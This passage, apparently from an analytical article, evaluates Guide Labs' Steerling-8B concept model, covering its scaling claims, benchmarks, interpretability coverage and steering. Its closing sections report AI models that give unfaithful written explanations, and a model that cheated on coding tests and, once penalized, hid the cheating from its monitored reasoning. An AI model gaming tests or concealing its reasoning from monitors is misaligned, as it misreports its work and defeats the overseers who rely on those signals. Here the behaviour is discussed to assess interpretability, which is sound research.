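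To discourage the model from relying on the residual, the program randomly sets some of it to zero, at a rate of 10 percent in the main run and 30 percent in a shorter final stage. To reduce leakage, it often replaces the model's concept values with the labels before computing the token scores. It does this every time at the start of training and half the time by the middle of the main run.

In a test on a smaller model, Guide Labs lowered this share to zero. It then took the tokens that each concept's vector favors most, and Mistral Small rated how well they fit the concept's name. The rating fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. In the final stage, Guide Labs reduced the share to zero for Steerling-8B too, because no labels are available when people use the model. This time the rating stayed at about 3.8. The stable rating is reassuring about the vectors, but it doesn't cover the concept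 values, so it couldn't detect leakage into them during this stage.

### Is the cost small and fixed?

Guide Labs says its concept module makes a language model slightly worse at predicting text, and that this cost doesn't grow with the model. It tested this with two types of model, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in blanks, each with and without the module. The main networks had between 10 million and 5 billion parameters. For each of four computing budgets $C$, Guide Labs found the size with the lowest loss $L^*$ and fitted a curve:

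$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

A higher $\alpha$ means the loss falls faster as the budget grows. A second formula estimates the lowest loss a model could reach with unlimited parameters and training text.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Fall in loss per tenfold budget | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.060 | 13% | 1.86 |
| Left to right, with concepts | 0.070 | 15% | 1.19 |
| Filling in blanks | 0.053 | 11% | 2.66 |
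| Filling in blanks, with concepts | 0.072 | 15% | 1.94 |

According to Guide Labs, the models with concepts did slightly worse at equal budgets, and the curves have the same slope. But the slopes in its table differ by more than their margins of error. If those slopes are right, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. The table's last column also shows the best loss they can reach as about 0.7 lower, which is just as odd, because constraining a model shouldn't lower that limit.

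Guide Labs has a plausible explanation for the steeper slopes. The concept list was the same length for every model, so it was disproportionately large for the smallest ones. Adding the module increased one network from 9 million parameters to 83 million, so the module made up 89 percent of the total, compared with only 5 percent for the 5-billion model. The smallest models therefore did unusually badly, which made the improvement with size look steeper. If so, the curves can't show that the loss in performance from adding the module is constant either.

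The tests also cover a narrow range of compute. The ordinary models had budgets of $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations and the concept models $10^{19}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$, so the two ranges overlap over only a factor of ten, although Guide Labs describes the tests as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B itself took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, 760 times the largest budget for an ordinary model in these tests.

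The fits also differ on how large a model to train. The best size is proportional to a power of $C$. The module increased the exponent from 0.53 to 0.62 for models that generate text from left to right, but decreased it from 0.63 to 0.50 for models that fill in blanks. The text of an appendix gives 0.686 instead of 0.50, though the appendix's table gives 0.503. If 0.686 were correct, the exponent would have increased for both types of model.

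Guide Labs also used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's loss. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the right tokens about 10 percent less probability than expected. This is fairly close for such a large jump in size. A forecast like this helps a company plan a concept model, but measuring how much the concepts worsen predictions would require an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. The small models' results make it look unlikely that this effect grows steeply with size, but they don't establish that it stays constant.

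Guide Labs reports that interpretability improves with scale, because larger models had lower concept losses and relied less on the residual. Steerling-8B's concept loss of about 0.002 is less impressive than it looks. It is apparently averaged over all 33,732 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given passage. If each passage had eight labels, roughly the number the labeling model assigned in a test, a program that gave every concept the same small probability would also score about 0.002. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports an AUC of 96.2 percent on new text, which is better evidence that the model recognizes concepts.

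### How it compares with other models

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six models of similar size on five tests of general knowledge and reasoning and two of mathematics. The table shows average percentage scores for each group of tests, and compute relative to Steerling-8B.

| Model | Training compute | General tests | Math tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 |
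| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 70.4 | 35.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B's average is about 11 percent below that of the other six, close to the 10 percent that Guide Labs gives. It beat LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of the math tests, and was about two points behind them on the rest. The lead probably comes from the training data, since its score on a test of grade-school math problems rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during a final training stage that included 16 billion tokens of math text.

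Guide Labs writes that Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained with comparable budgets. This comparison leaves out LLaDA, which also fills in blanks, used about as much compute as LLaMA 2 and scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' reports, and the models' training data differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of the concept module. All six date from 2023 to early 2025, so the table doesn't show how far Steerling-8B is behind current models.

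### How much of a prediction people can read

Guide Labs measures coverage by comparing the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

Guide Labs' average for Steerling-8B is 0.876, but this counts unknown concepts as well as known ones. In the invented example for "stocks", the known part contributes 2, the unknown part 3.5 and the residual 1.5. The formula gives 5.5 out of 7, or 79 percent, although the named concept accounts for only 29 percent. The average of 0.876 is therefore only an upper limit on the share that people can read by name. People could try to name the unknown concepts afterwards, but they would face the same difficulties as with sparse autoencoders.

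In its announcement, Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on its performance on several tests. This shows that the concepts carry most of the information the model needs, which the exact sum alone could not show. But the result again covers known and unknown concepts together. Performance suffered much more when Guide Labs trained a smaller model without any residual, so the residual may be more important for learning than for producing answers.

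Even if every term in the sum had a name, the sum would explain only the last step. The 32 layers before the split are as opaque as those of any other transformer, and Guide Labs doesn't claim otherwise. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts behind part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These names describe the topic and would probably be much the same for bad advice. Similarly, a concept such as "arithmetic" can't explain why a model wrote 56 rather than 54.

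### Steering happens before the split

An editor who deletes a concept's contribution at the split can calculate every token's new score in advance, but even this simple edit has side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept about publishing from the scores, words such as "Publisher" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" became more likely because their weights pointed away from the concept. Guide Labs therefore subtracts the concept only from tokens whose scores the concept raises.

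To make the model write about a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector, at an adjustable strength, to the hidden state at each blank, in every layer from a chosen one onward. The remaining layers then transform the changed numbers in ways nobody can follow, so the exact sum doesn't predict the effect and applies to the new scores only after the model has computed them. Once the first words change, they also affect what the model writes next.

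At first, steering could not activate about a third of the concepts, no matter how strongly the vector was added. Guide Labs attributes this to the model not having been trained with added vectors. It therefore included four short steering phases in the final stage of training. In these phases, the program added a concept's vector and rewarded the model for activating the concept and for choosing words with a high lift for it.

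The table shows results for randomly chosen concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
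| Steering before the final stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the final stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept come through more strongly than prompting did, but it made the text worse. Even after the extra training, steering's combined score was only about equal to that of prompting the earlier version of the model. Steering is still useful for someone who can't rely on the model to follow instructions.

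In a safety test reported in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), researchers either suppressed concepts that were active in harmful answers or copied the concept values of the reply "I cannot help with that" onto a harmful prompt. The share of harmful prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80 to 29 percent. Guide Labs calls this better than training on 10,000 corrective examples, but that training was done on a version of LLaMA, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from differences between the models. The test also used only prompts from harmful categories. Copying a refusal onto every prompt would block harmless questions too, so a useful system would still need a way to determine when to intervene.

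### Could the labels be decoration?

A user of the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection in a short post, also titled *Steerling-8B*. The user suspects that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no causal role in its decisions. The user calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a phrase the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses for training an AI on the output of the tools meant to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce good readings from the tool without otherwise changing how it works. The user based the objection on the announcement and asked specialists for their views.

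The architecture partly answers this concern. The concept values in Steerling-8B are terms in every token's score, whereas a separate monitor can show anything without affecting the output. Steering the model by pushing a concept's vector into the network also changes what it writes about. Guide Labs chose the labels before training and trained the model to predict them from text, much as Koh and colleagues did with bone spurs, and nobody trained the model to make its misbehavior look harmless to an inspector.

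But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The residual makes the three parts add up regardless of what the known concepts contain, and the unknown concepts learn to supply everything the labels leave out. The model could therefore detect "investing" correctly and still choose its words mainly through unnamed concepts, even with a high AUC, good names and a concept contribution of 0.876.

A direct test would be to remove only the known concepts, keep the other two parts unchanged, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Researchers could repeat this with random vectors of the same size to see whether the particular concepts matter. They could also delete one concept and check whether the text changes only where it should. All the figures here come from Guide Labs, but it has released the model's weights, so outside groups can run these tests.

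### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models all seem to be gray boxes, since people can read and edit each step, and later steps take the earlier ones as input. A written step can explain why a model answered 56, which a topic label can't do, and it doesn't require a concept list.

However, the model's internal layers can work out an answer without using the written steps, which may be just a plausible justification for it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

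Penalizing a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning even less informative. In an experiment that OpenAI published in 2025, a model learning to program sometimes cheated on its tests and wrote in its reasoning that it would. When the researchers penalized such statements, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The forum user had this danger in mind, and it is better documented for written reasoning than for concept layers. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

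A reader can test a written step in the same way as a concept value, by changing it and letting the model continue. If the step reads "7 × 8 = 54" and the model still answers 56 without correcting it, the model didn't rely on that step. If the answer does change, the model used the step, but other influences on the answer may not appear in the text.
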